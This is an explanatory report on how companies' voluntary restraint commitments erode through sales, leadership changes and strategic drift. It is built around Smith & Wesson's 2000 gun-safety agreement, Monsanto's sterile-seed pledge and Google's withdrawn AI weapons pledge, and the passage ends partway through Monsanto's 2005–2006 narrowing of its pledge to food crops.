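# How corporate restraint erodes when leaders, owners and strategies change

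## What is corporate restraint, and in what ways can it end?

Corporate restraint is a company's decision to hold back from a product, a class of buyer or a use of its technology that the law allows. The decision becomes a restraint commitment when the company promises that it will not make, sell or permit some use of a product it could lawfully offer. These promises seldom have an end date. But chief executives retire, owners sell and strategies change, and the promise then passes to a successor, a later owner or chief executive who did not make it.

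On 17 March 2000, Smith & Wesson, the largest gun manufacturer in the United States, agreed with the Clinton administration and with state and local governments to change how it designed, distributed and marketed its guns (US Department of Housing and Urban Development [HUD], 2000). Saf-T-Hammer bought Smith & Wesson in May 2001, and the Bush administration abandoned the agreement, according to a later note on *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (NRA-ILA, 2000), a page from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which had opposed the deal.

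In October 1999, the seed company Monsanto promised not to commercialize technology that makes a crop's seeds sterile. Its chief executive made the promise in a letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (Shapiro, 1999). Several owners have since inherited the pledge.

After thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end a project with the Pentagon, Google published principles in June 2018 that ruled out artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Pichai was still chief executive when Google removed the pledge in February 2025 (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

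Restraint can survive a sale and can end without one, so any one of these cases would mislead on its own. Smith & Wesson's agreement ended around the time of a sale, but Monsanto's pledge survived several sales, and Google dropped its pledge without a sale or a new chief executive.

### What counts as a restraint commitment

A company's promise to obey the law is not restraint, because it adds nothing to the law. US law had prohibited the manufacture of large-capacity magazines since September 1994, but older ones were still in circulation in 2000. Smith & Wesson went further than the law by promising that its new designs would not accept those older magazines. HUD's official summary of terms, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of Housing and Urban Development*, lists this promise alongside duties to act, such as supplying a lock with every gun and spending 2% of annual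 firearms revenue on guns that only an authorized user can fire. Only the terms that rule out a design, a buyer or a sale are restraint commitments.

Google's list was also mixed in that only some of its promises clearly went beyond the law. Companies may lawfully build weapons, so the promise not to build them was restraint, but the promise to avoid technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law" was close to a promise of compliance.

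Restraint is harder to distinguish from leaving an unprofitable market, because in both cases an outsider sees only that the product does not appear. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that governments and inventors delayed or abandoned, Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. He argues that observers often misread such decisions as proof that the technology would never have worked, but grants that sometimes the people who stopped a project did think it unworkable or too expensive. Motives can also combine, as when nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both cost and fears about risk.

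Monsanto's pledge has this ambiguity. Shapiro wrote that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, that the version it expected to gain by merging with the seed company Delta & Pine Land was at least five years from market, and that its usefulness was "speculative". Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, likewise calls the commercial potential "uncertain" and adds that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering at the time. So the company gave up little in 1999. The pledge is still a restraint commitment because it covers the future. If the market improves, a company that merely shelved a weak product can take it up again, but one that promised not to sell it must keep the promise, break it or find a way out. A promise made from mixed motives still counts, but its early years reveal little about its strength, because the company gives up little by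 keeping it until the product looks profitable.

### The forms a commitment can take

Commitments to restraint differ in how far outsiders can force a company to keep them. The weakest form is a statement of principle made to the public. The pre-2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application that "we will not pursue". The wording left room for judgment. The weapons item covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and the surveillance item covered only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The document ended with the caveat that "this list may evolve". Google had received nothing in return for the list and could rewrite it without anyone's consent.

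A public pledge to a named recipient is a little stronger. Shapiro wrote to Gordon Conway, the foundation's president, who had raised concerns about sterile seeds with Monsanto's board that June. Conway gave nothing in return for the promise, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce such promises. But a named recipient knows exactly what the company promised and can object with some authority if it breaks its word. Monsanto ruled out sterile seeds unconditionally, but for other methods of protecting its genes, such as switching off a single engineered trait, it promised only to wait until an independent review was complete and it had responded to the concerns raised.

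Some public promises have more legal force than they appear to. When Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, warned both companies that the purchase "would not nullify" WhatsApp's privacy promises to its users, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014). Breaking those promises could count as a deceptive or unfair practice. According to the FTC guidance in the Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*, a buyer must either handle the data as the seller promised or get permission for any material change from the customers who received the promise. The guidance protects people who relied on a promise when they handed over data, but it does not obviously help someone who only read that a company would not build weapons.

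In a contract, each side gives something up, and the counterparty (the person or body that received the promise) can sue over a breach. Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 lawsuits when it negotiated its agreement, according to a history by Smoking Gun. The governments that signed agreed to drop their pending suits against the company and not to file equivalent new ones. In exchange, they got the design and sales terms and a five-member oversight commission, on which the manufacturer chose one member.

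A consent decree is stronger still. It is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a company that disobeys it risks a finding of contempt, as the encyclopedia entry *Consent Decree* explains. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), Texas officials had settled a suit over children's health care by accepting a decree of about 80 pages, but later argued that a federal court could not enforce it unless they had also broken federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, writing that courts are "not reduced to approving consent decrees and hoping for compliance". It also took seriously the concern that a detailed decree can constrain officials who take office later, and said that a court may modify a decree when circumstances change. The party that wants the change must show a reason for it.

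Smith & Wesson's terms provided for both of the stronger forms, since the parties were to make the agreement "enforceable as a court order and as a contract". But a settlement becomes a court order only once a court enters it, so that clause was a promise about a later step.

### What a sale does to the promise

Larkfield, a hypothetical small drone maker, has promised never to build armed drones, once on its website and once in a contract with a university, which in exchange licensed it a navigation patent at a low price. Brandt, a defence company, now wants to buy the business. Which of these promises Brandt takes on depends on how it makes the purchase.

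In a stock purchase, Brandt buys Larkfield's shares from their owners. Larkfield remains the same legal entity with the same contracts, so the university can still enforce the promise against it. Most commercial contracts also state that they bind a party's "successor and assigns". According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Making Sure Your Contract Rights Don't Spin Away* (2017), that standard clause and the law of stock purchases and mergers together keep the agreement attached to the business that signed it in most transactions. But the promise generally doesn't bind Larkfield's new parent, so Brandt can build armed drones in another subsidiary unless the contract also covers affiliated companies. The website statement stays up until Brandt's managers remove it, and the university has no contractual ground to object when they do.

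If Larkfield merges into Brandt, Larkfield ceases to exist and Brandt takes over its obligations by operation of law. For companies incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of many large US firms, the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025) makes the surviving company subject to "all the restrictions, disabilities and duties" of each company that merged, and others can enforce them as if it had contracted them itself. The university now has a claim against Brandt directly. If Brandt already sells armed drones, the exact wording of the old promise matters, because a clause that a small civilian firm could easily keep might put Brandt in breach on the first day.

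Buyers can avoid that result with a reverse triangular merger. Brandt sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into Larkfield and disappears, leaving Brandt as Larkfield's owner. Kaduboski (2013) explains in *Delaware Clarifies Impact of Common Merger Structure on Contractual Anti-Assignment Clauses* that the net effect is that of a stock sale. Lawyers had been unsure whether such a deal counts as an assignment, a transfer of the target's contracts to someone else, which many contracts forbid. A Delaware court left the question open in 2011 and settled it in the same case two years later, when it dismissed the claim that the merger had assigned the target's rights, according to Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. By that reasoning, Larkfield's contract, including the promise, would stay with Larkfield, and the university could not use a ban on assignment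 to block the takeover.

An asset purchase threatens the promise most. Brandt buys Larkfield's factory, designs and parts, hires its engineers and leaves the university contract behind. Larkfield is still bound by its promise to the university but no longer makes any drones, and Brandt, which does make them, never signed the contract. In the United States, a buyer of assets generally does not take on the seller's liabilities. Ballard Spahr's *The Art of the Bad Deal* (2020) recounts that the Supreme Court regarded this rule as beyond dispute some 130 years ago. Lawyers at Freshfields note that a buyer who wants to minimize inherited liability is often better off buying assets than shares.

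Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* lists four exceptions that courts make. The buyer is liable if it expressly or impliedly assumed the seller's liabilities, if the deal was in substance a merger, if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the parties meant to defraud the seller's creditors. According to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, these exceptions can pass on ordinary contract liabilities as well as claims over defective products, though Texas has abolished the merger and continuation exceptions by statute. If Larkfield's owners took Brandt shares as payment and then dissolved Larkfield, the university might persuade a court outside Texas that the sale was in substance a merger. The university's patent is probably better protection, because if Brandt needs the navigation system, it needs a licence, which the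 university can refuse unless Brandt repeats the promise.

### What sets the ending off, and how it happens

A company can abandon a promise after it is sold, but also after it appoints a new chief executive. The appointment doesn't change the company's legal duties under its contracts. It does change who exercises discretion, and keeping to a statement of principle is almost entirely a matter of discretion. A new owner can also bring in a new chief executive. After Saf-T-Hammer bought Smith & Wesson, Bob Scott, a former vice-president of the company, returned to run it. A new US president had also taken office a few months earlier, so it is difficult to say how much the sale itself mattered.

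In strategic drift, a company gradually weakens its commitment through exceptions, rewording or new lines of business, under the same owners and often the same leaders. Of the main cases, Google comes closest to this pattern, although the deletion itself happened on a single day.

A commitment can end in several ways. The most direct is open repudiation, in which the company announces that it will no longer keep its promise. This risks bad publicity and, if there is a contract, a lawsuit. A company under a consent decree can instead lawfully ask the court to change the order.

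A company narrows a promise when it keeps the promise in name but reduces what it covers. *Is gun maker's deal with U.S. off target?* (Weisman, 2000) reported that within a month of signing its agreement, Smith & Wesson posted a "clarification" on its website that would have gutted much of it. Administration officials treated the clarification mainly as public relations but said they were willing to go to court. The company posted it more than a year before the sale, which makes it hard to blame the new owner alone.

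In a quiet deletion, the company removes a promise without announcing the removal. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the 2025 revision, presented three new "core tenets" and did not mention that Google had removed its list of excluded applications. Senator Markey's office (2025) complained to the company that the post "made no reference to the removal". Google's next annual report (2026) described the principles only as "updated last year". The press had noticed the removal within a day, so a deletion that the company does not announce can still attract a lot of attention.

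Non-enforcement ends a commitment when the counterparty stops insisting on it, even though the text stays the same. The Bush administration, for example, abandoned the Smith & Wesson agreement, although cities, counties and states had also been parties to it. More enforceable commitments do not always last longer. Smith & Wesson's was the strongest of the three on paper, but it lost its federal backer after one election. Google's list, which no outsider had a contractual right to enforce, stood for more than six years.

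Finally, law can replace a promise. If a legislature banned armed drones, Larkfield would still not build them, but it would be complying with the law, and its promise would be redundant. A company may also point to outside rules that don't fully replace its promise. In its 2025 post, Google cited frameworks for safe AI from the G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, but a framework for developing a technology safely does not prohibit using it in weapons. Even a real ban leaves some risk, because a legislature can repeal it, and by then the company may have let its own promise lapse.

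## Why did Smith & Wesson's gun-safety agreement collapse?

Smith & Wesson's agreement with the Clinton administration had mostly failed before the company was sold. Gun owners boycotted the company, no other gun maker signed, the cities continued their lawsuits, and the administration that took office in January 2001 had no interest in the terms. When Saf-T-Hammer bought the company that May, little was left to abandon except a consent decree in Boston, which lasted another eleven months.

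### What each side promised

Under the agreement, available in full on the contract archive Law Insider (2000), Smith & Wesson had to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and build a lock into every gun within 24 months. The 2% of firearms revenue was for authorized-user, or "smart gun", technology, which the company had to put into all new designs within 36 months. If the eight largest sellers in the United States agreed to put it into all their guns, Smith & Wesson would do the same.

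The dealer code was more ambitious. Smith & Wesson would sell only through dealers and distributors who agreed in writing to its rules. Dealers had to train and test their staff, and a customer who bought several handguns could take only one home that day and had to wait 14 days for the rest. Dealers could not sell magazines holding more than ten rounds or semi-automatic assault weapons, regardless of when they were made. They also had to stay out of gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks. Under the government's interpretation, the code covered every gun in the shop, so a dealer who wanted to stock Smith & Wesson would have had to change how the shop sold every other brand.

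The Oversight Commission would have one member from the company, two from the cities and counties, one from the states and one from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers. It would decide by majority vote and could order the company to stop supplying a dealer. Its staff could inspect the company and the company's dealers.

In return, the cities, counties and states agreed to dismiss Smith & Wesson from their suits "with prejudice", which would bar them from bringing the same claims again. The federal departments had not sued, so they promised only not to do so. When HUD announced the agreement, it explained that the administration had said only that it could support a class action by the country's 3,200 public housing authorities.

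This made the promised court order hard to get. A judge enters such an order in a lawsuit, and only the cities and counties had sued. The federal government, which had the most power to enforce the terms, therefore had no case in which to get an order, and each city or county would have had to seek one in its own court.

### How little the company received

In June 2000, HUD said in *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000) that 17 local governments had already dropped their suits. But Smith & Wesson wrote in its annual report for the year to April 2002, *Form 10-KSB* (2002), that nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed the agreement had suits pending at the time, and that none of the nine had dismissed its suit under the agreement. (The filing misdates the signing to March 2002.) The company had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing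 that the agreement did not bind it. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* had reported much the same in May 2001: only Boston had dropped the company from its suit, and about 20 suits were still pending against gun makers. HUD was probably counting governments that had pledged to drop their suits but had not yet done so.

Smith & Wesson got more relief from lawsuits through the courts than from the agreement's signatories. By the middle of 2002, courts had dismissed the suits of Bridgeport, Miami-Dade and Atlanta, all of which had signed, and those of Philadelphia and New Orleans. The Atlanta and New Orleans cases failed because state legislatures had passed laws against such suits. The rulings protected the whole industry, including rivals that had promised nothing.

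The company had also expected more police business. The day after the announcement, HUD Secretary Andrew Cuomo and the mayors of Atlanta, Detroit and Miami promised to favour Smith & Wesson when buying guns, according to NRA-ILA. Cuomo built a coalition of governments around this preference, which opponents in Congress tried to stop. In July 2000 the House of Representatives defeated an amendment by Representative John Hostettler, 214 to 204. In HUD's *Statement by Secretary Andrew Cuomo* (2000), Cuomo welcomed the defeat as the failure of one "avenue of attack" on the company. The coalition still failed. Hausman, a columnist for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, explained in August 2001 that other gun makers had refused to sign and many police agencies did not want to take part.

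### The boycott and the first retreat

Gun owners punished Smith & Wesson immediately, but estimates of the lost sales differ. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* put the drop at 40%, while company spokesman Ken Jorgensen said sales had fallen by roughly half, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The company laid off about 125 workers in October 2000.

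Smith & Wesson had other troubles besides the boycott. The Los Angeles Times put its sales at about $50 million in 2000, against a record $150 million in 1995, and blamed the boycott for only part of the decline in 2000. If these figures are comparable, sales had already fallen by at least a third from their peak before the company signed the agreement. But a weak market can't explain the drop in 2000. By Hausman's figures, federal tax receipts on guns and ammunition were running ahead of the previous year, so customers were still buying guns, but fewer from Smith & Wesson.

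The company began to retreat in April 2000, when it issued a "clarification" of the agreement. The Violence Policy Center (2000), a gun-control group that thought the agreement worthless, compared the two documents clause by clause. The agreement barred dealers from gun shows unless "all sales by any seller" followed a background check. Smith & Wesson now read this as covering only its own products, and not private sales. Reason's *Gun Dealers* (2000) pointed out that private sales were the only ones for which federal law did not already require a check, so under this reading the clause added nothing to existing law. Dealers also had to make sure that an adult accompanied anyone under 18 near the guns, but the company decided that a sign might be enough.

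The company's reading is hard to reconcile with the words "any seller", but its practical objection was stronger. Weisman quoted Jorgensen as saying, "We can't agree to control things that we have no way to control." One manufacturer had little power over what a dealer did with another manufacturer's guns, and a dealer who disliked the code could stop stocking Smith & Wesson.

Smith & Wesson said it would keep its promises on locks and smart-gun research, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson backs away from gun deal*. Keeping those promises required little change, since the Violence Policy Center noted that the company was already supplying trigger locks with all its handguns and working on smart guns. The company backed out of the terms that would have changed how dealers sold guns.

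### No rival joined

The boycott would have hurt Smith & Wesson less if other manufacturers had also signed. As it was, angry customers could buy a Glock or a Ruger instead. The drafters seem to have understood this risk, because several clauses depended on other companies joining. One would have made Smith & Wesson match any stricter terms that other manufacturers accepted, once the companies involved together accounted for half of US handgun sales.

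Glock came closest to joining. According to Smoking Gun, its general counsel attended some of the secret talks in February 2000 but withdrew in early March, and the company looked at the terms again after the announcement before rejecting them. In 2000, HUD responded to news reports that some manufacturers would stop negotiating until the November election, hoping George W. Bush would win and outlaw the suits. Cuomo later recalled that the manufacturers' position was, in essence, "We can wait this out."

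Other gunmakers had good reason to wait. By 2000, thirteen states had already passed laws against city lawsuits, including Bush's Texas. A company that signed would immediately take on the costs of the agreement in exchange for protection it might soon get without signing. Smith & Wesson therefore bore those costs alone, and it warned in its 2002 annual report that compliance could hurt handgun sales "particularly because none of our competitors are bound by similar agreements".

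### A new chief executive and a stronger promise

Ed Shultz, the chief executive who had negotiated the agreement, had left the job by September 2000. Quartz reported that he moved to another division of Tomkins, the British conglomerate that owned Smith & Wesson. *Former Smith & Wesson CEO* (2021), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, attributed his removal to the backlash from gun owners. If the commitment had depended on Shultz, it should have ended when he left.

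On 11 December 2000 the company signed a separate, more enforceable agreement with the City of Boston and its public health commission. This one did become a consent decree, probably because Boston had a live lawsuit. The city was seeking up to $100 million from gun manufacturers, as the Springfield Union-News reported in *Gunmaker, Hub drop control deal* (2002), and Smith & Wesson could get out of the suit only by settling.

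Smith & Wesson had learned from the spring, and its agreement with Boston had narrower terms, though a judge could enforce them. The Boston text, also on Law Insider, applied the dealer rules only to guns that the company had made. In April, the company had claimed that the federal agreement was limited in the same way. Under the Boston terms, Smith & Wesson had to make only its "best efforts" to put smart-gun technology into new designs, and it could miss the 36-month target if the technology was not feasible, provided that it kept spending the 2%. The agreement had no Oversight Commission, but a liaison appointed by the city could ask the court to make the company cut off a dealer.

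### The federal government walks away

Nine days after Bush took office, Schakowsky (2001), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to ask him to keep the agreement. About 90 House members petitioned HUD to abandon the purchasing coalition. On 1 August 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that HUD was not enforcing the agreement. According to a summary in Join Together's *HUD Not Enforcing Smith & Wesson Agreement* (2001), a HUD official said the administration regarded the agreement as a memorandum of understanding that bound neither side. "In fact, HUD is not doing anything with it," the official said. Smith & Wesson said it had not heard from HUD and was still a defendant in many of the lawsuits.

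The following year the company told investors that the agreement was "not legally binding for numerous reasons" and that it had "informal confirmation" that HUD would not try to enforce it. It did not list the reasons, and it cautioned that a court might disagree. The agreement's text counts against the company's claim, since the parties had signed a document they described as enforceable and each side had promised something of value. The company's best argument was probably that the cities had not kept their side, because a party that has not performed a contract is badly placed to enforce it against the other. No court ruled on whether the agreement was binding.

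New York, Connecticut and the eleven cities and counties did not need HUD's permission to sue, yet Smoking Gun records that nobody enforced the agreement. The cities that had kept their lawsuits would have had an awkward case, and they may have preferred to keep claiming damages.

Jon Cowan, who worked on the agreement as Cuomo's chief of staff, told HuffPost that a Gore administration would have "actively and aggressively enforced" it. That is plausible, but Cowan had a stake in the agreement, and the Clinton administration never went to court over it in the nine months it had left after the clarification. A friendly administration might have achieved partial compliance. Smith & Wesson drafted a dealer contract that included most of the code but covered only its own guns, and Hausman was still describing the draft in August 2001. In the meantime, the company renewed its distributors' old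 contracts without the new terms.

### What the sale changed

Tomkins bought Smith & Wesson for $112.5 million in 1987. In May 2001 it sold the company to Saf-T-Hammer, a start-up with five employees, for $15 million, with $5 million due at closing and the rest a year later. Smith & Wesson also owed Tomkins a debt that was not part of the price. According to the sale contract, filed with Saf-T-Hammer's *Form 8-K* (2001), the two sides reduced this debt to $50 million, Smith & Wesson repaid $20 million right after closing, and Saf-T-Hammer guaranteed the remaining $30 million. Tomkins therefore stood to collect $65 million in all, although $20 million of that was cash its own subsidiary already held. The Los Angeles Times attributed the low price to the lawsuits and the boycott. To that extent the agreement helped cause the sale, because it brought on the boycott and failed to end the lawsuits.

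The transaction was a stock purchase, so the company that had signed both agreements remained a party to them. Neither agreement has a clause about successors in the texts on Law Insider, but this made little difference because the signatory had not changed.

The lawyers who wrote the sale contract treated the promises as still in force. In the contract, the buyer declared that it had reviewed both agreements, acknowledged that Smith & Wesson was a party to them, and agreed to indemnify Tomkins against the company's liabilities. A year later, Smith & Wesson was telling investors that the federal agreement did not bind it.

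Tomkins did not, however, make the buyer promise to keep the safety terms, though it imposed other conditions to protect its loan. It limited the dividends that Smith & Wesson could pay, required the company to stay in its ordinary line of business, and made the buyer certify its compliance twice a year. On the two safety agreements, it asked only for the acknowledgement. Neither Boston nor HUD could rely on even that, because another clause denied outsiders any rights under the contract.

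Saf-T-Hammer, Smith & Wesson's new owner, made trigger locks and gun safes, so it seemed unlikely to undermine a gun-safety agreement. Its chief executive, Mitchell Saltz, planned to build its lock into Smith & Wesson guns at a cost of about $12 each. Asked about the agreement, Saltz told the Associated Press, "We need to sit down with the lawyers from both sides." But the new owners had not made the promise and had strong reason to win back angry customers. The Union-News later reported that they had backed away from the agreement as much as they could.

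Research spending is one of the few items in the annual report that can be compared before and after the sale. Smith & Wesson put in less of its own money than it had promised in both years, but the shortfall was smaller after the sale. In fiscal 2001, which ended days before the sale, the company spent $850,000 on developing new products, and the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, reimbursed $820,000 of that through smart-gun grants. The company therefore spent only about $30,000 of its own money in its first full year after the promise, when Tomkins still owned it. In fiscal 2002, under the new owners, it spent $1.9 million and was reimbursed $1.3 million. It had promised 2% of handgun sales, or about $1.2 million that year, so its own $600,000 was half of what it owed, unless the grants count towards the total.

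The sale was a minor cause. Smith & Wesson wanted to escape the agreement because it faced a boycott, no other company had signed, and the lawsuits continued. It was able to escape because nobody with the power to enforce the agreement did so. The company would have had the same motive and faced the same lack of enforcement if Tomkins had kept it. HUD could still have sued the company under its new owners if it had been determined to.

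### Boston gives up its decree

The sale did not affect Boston's court decree, but the city gave it up voluntarily. In April 2002, a month after dropping its suit against the other gun manufacturers, Boston asked the court to vacate the decree, with Smith & Wesson's agreement. The court did so and dismissed the city's claims against the company with prejudice. Smith & Wesson now had the kind of dismissal it was promised in 2000, with no remaining obligations in return.

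Both sides said that Massachusetts law had overtaken the decree, and their agreement gives that explanation some weight. John Rosenthal, the founder of the Boston group Stop Handgun Violence, called the city's decision practical and told the Union-News that the lawsuit had mattered more before the courts upheld the state's new gun rules. Lawrence Keane, the general counsel of a gun manufacturers' trade group, said that much of the decree "was already Massachusetts law".

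A state's consumer rules cover only part of what Boston gave up, because they apply only to guns sold in that state, while the decree set design standards for every model Smith & Wesson sold. The end of the decree also released the company from the 2% for research, a December 2002 deadline for internal locks, and the dealer rules. Smith & Wesson was supposed to write those rules into its dealer contracts in 2001 and never did, officials told the newspaper. Even a consent decree had not produced compliance with the dealer rules, the hardest term, and the city chose to end the decree rather than ask the judge to enforce it.

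### Whether the promise was coerced

Critics had a simpler explanation for the collapse, that the government had extracted the promise by threat. NRA-ILA carried the lobby's description of the agreement as "a futile act of craven self-interest", and elsewhere called the cities' lawsuits "reckless". The agreement's negotiators did not really deny the pressure. Clinton told reporters that the proposed housing suit was meant to make manufacturers change "irresponsible marketing practices", not to get money from them, and Cuomo later wrote that any suit could have bankrupted the industry, according to Smoking Gun.

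The court record strengthens the critics' case. Only one case blaming Smith & Wesson for criminal shootings had reached a jury, and the company won it in February 1999, a year before it signed. Most of the cities' suits decided by 2002 also failed. This suggests that the company signed more to avoid the cost and risk of defending dozens of cases than to avoid a likely defeat. But companies often settle doubtful lawsuits, and those settlements are binding. Shultz did not describe the agreement as extortion either, and said in 2021 that "both sides were genuinely trying to come to some agreement".

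Smith & Wesson had agreed to the terms to escape lawsuits, so it had less reason to keep them each time a court dismissed a case or a state banned such suits. In 2005 Congress gave the gun industry broad protection from these lawsuits.

### The move into military-style rifles

In its 2002 annual report, the company still told investors that it did not make "assault weapons" as a 1994 federal law defined them. Congress let the law expire in 2004. Two years later Smith & Wesson introduced the M&P15, a military-style semi-automatic rifle, and Michael Golden, by then its chief executive, said the line "fills a tremendous gap in the marketplace", according to Quartz. By 2010 the company was selling more than 100,000 such rifles a year and earning record profits, according to HuffPost, which also describes a new line of high-capacity pistols as part of the recovery.

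The agreement of 2000 would have obstructed both products. It barred authorized dealers from selling semi-automatic assault weapons, but it borrowed its definition from the federal law, so lawyers could have argued about whether that clause still applied after the law expired. The agreement itself spelled out the limit on magazines, barring the company and its dealers from selling any that held more than ten rounds. These terms cost Smith & Wesson little while the federal ban lasted. They would have become expensive when the ban expired in 2004, but by then there had been no decree to enforce for two years.

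Massachusetts legislators later proposed banning the manufacture of such rifles in the state. In 2021 Smith & Wesson announced that it would move its headquarters to Tennessee, and it opened the new site in October 2023 as part of a $125 million relocation (Fortune, 2023).

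## What happened to Monsanto's sterile-seed pledge as its owners changed?

No court order or oversight commission backed Monsanto's pledge, yet it lasted far longer than Smith & Wesson's agreement. The company repeated it under new owners and new chief executives, backed away from a narrower version in 2006, and never sold sterile seed. The pledge probably had little to do with that, since Delta & Pine Land, which co-owned the original patent, openly intended to sell sterile seed and never did either.

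### How the technology works

Delta & Pine Land, mainly a cotton-seed business, developed the system with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). They applied for a patent in June 1995 and received it in March 1998. The abstract of *Control of plant gene expression* (1998) describes a plant with three added genes. The first changes the plant, and in the sterile-seed version it makes a toxin that kills the plant's embryos. Its promoter, the DNA that switches it on, is active only briefly, late in seed development. A blocking sequence between the promoter and the gene prevents the plant from making the toxin. The second gene makes a recombinase, an enzyme that can cut out the blocking sequence. The third makes a repressor, a protein that keeps the second gene off.

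While the repressor works, the plants are fertile, and the company can multiply its seed for any number of generations. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that disables the repressor (the antibiotic tetracycline, in one version). The recombinase then cuts out the blocking sequence, which joins the toxin gene to its promoter. The farmer's crop still grows normally because that promoter is not yet active. When the next generation of seeds is nearly mature, the promoter switches on and the toxin kills their embryos. The farmer can eat or sell the grain but can't grow another crop from it.

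RAFI, a Canadian campaign group that later renamed itself ETC Group, warned about the patent within four weeks of its grant. In *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), it pointed out that the patent covered every plant species and even conventionally bred seed. Opponents soon named the technology "Terminator".

Their main objection concerned poor farmers. Conway, the Rockefeller Foundation's president, told Monsanto's board that an estimated 80% of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America depended on saved seed, according to *Monsanto drops the terminator*. These farmers generally save seed from the plants that did best on their own land, which also adapts the crop to local conditions. In principle they could have kept planting older, fertile varieties, but RAFI's director, Pat Mooney, expected companies to build sterility into every later improvement,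 leaving anyone who refused it "on the sidelines with your old technology". Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?* quotes that remark, along with a USDA spokesman saying the technology was meant partly "to open up new markets in Second and Third World countries".

Defenders of the technology had two reasonable replies. Farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed every year, because the offspring of hybrids are uneven and often yield badly. Sterility could also stop engineered genes from spreading to neighbouring fields, which many critics of genetically modified (GM) crops wanted.

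### What Shapiro ruled out

In his letter of 4 October 1999, Shapiro committed Monsanto "not to commercialize gene protection systems that render seed sterile". He exempted no crop or country, but he ruled out only commercial use, so Monsanto could still study these systems, patent them and argue for them in public.

Shapiro treated methods that switch off only an engineered trait differently from sterile seed. A farmer who replanted such seed would still get a crop, but without the engineered trait, such as insect resistance. Shapiro disclosed that Monsanto held patents on such methods and had studied one. He wrote that the company was not investing in them at the time but did "not rule out their future development and use". In 2006 Monsanto's British office quoted that sentence as though it covered sterile seed.

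RAFI disputed Shapiro's statement that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) attributed to the company a sterility patent published in November 1997 as WO 9744465. The WO prefix marks an international application, not a granted patent, so Shapiro and RAFI may both have been right. If Monsanto did have its own research, it gave up slightly more than the letter implied.

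The pledge was also partly about who might own Monsanto next. Graham writes that the controversy risked scaring off potential international suitors. A promise that made the company easier to sell or merge was likely to suit a new owner, at least at first. Graham adds that the Rockefeller Foundation had its own GM rice programme to protect, so Conway was not opposed to biotechnology and Monsanto could not dismiss him as an opponent.

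### A merger, a spin-off and a new Monsanto

In 2000 Monsanto merged with the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn and became Pharmacia Corporation. Two years later the agricultural business separated from Pharmacia as a new company, again called Monsanto, according to *Bayer Rounds Up Monsanto*, from Auburn University's Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures. The company whose chief executive had signed the letter was now a drug maker, and the Monsanto that sold seed was a different legal entity. The managers of the seed business chose to repeat the pledge, and its survival depended on that choice because it was a public statement and not a contract.

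Monsanto had meanwhile abandoned its first attempt to merge with Delta & Pine Land, so it did not acquire the patent. ETC Group later dated the withdrawal to the end of 1998, but Shapiro still described the merger as pending in October 1999. The USDA, which co-owned the patent, did not share Monsanto's caution. In June 1999 a senior USDA official told RAFI that the department wanted the technology widely licensed, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won’t Commercialize Terminator*. RAFI's *USDA says yes to Terminator* (2001) reported that the department agreed in August 2001 to license the technology to Delta & Pine Land.

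In February 2003 Roger Krueger of Monsanto publicly defended the kind of technology that Shapiro had renounced. He and Harry Collins of Delta & Pine Land wrote a position paper for the International Seed Federation, a trade body, which went to an expert panel of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. They argued that genetic use restriction technologies, which include sterile seed and trait switches, could benefit farms of every size. According to ETC Group's *Monsanto Promotes Terminator Seed Technology* (2003), some large seed companies had thought the paper too risky to publish.

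ETC Group blamed a "total loss of corporate memory". Shapiro had left long before, the chief executive of the new Monsanto had resigned in December 2002, and the group could not find the 1999 letter on the company's website. But the paper did not break the pledge, because Shapiro had never promised that Monsanto would keep quiet about sterile seed. Monsanto later said that Krueger had represented trade bodies and had not advocated "terminator" specifically. That defence is weak, because the paper listed sterility among the benefits. It said that if engineered genes escaped to wild plants, the offspring might be "unable to form a viable seed".

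### The narrowing to food crops

In its Pledge Report for 2005, Monsanto described its 1999 promise as a promise not to commercialize sterile seed "in food crops". The company also wrote that it did not rule out using "one of these technologies" in the future and would study the matter case by case. Greenpeace (2006) observed that this left room for sterile cotton, tobacco, grass and crops grown to make drugs. Cotton was the most important because it was the main crop of Delta & Pine Land, which Monsanto was about to try again to buy.

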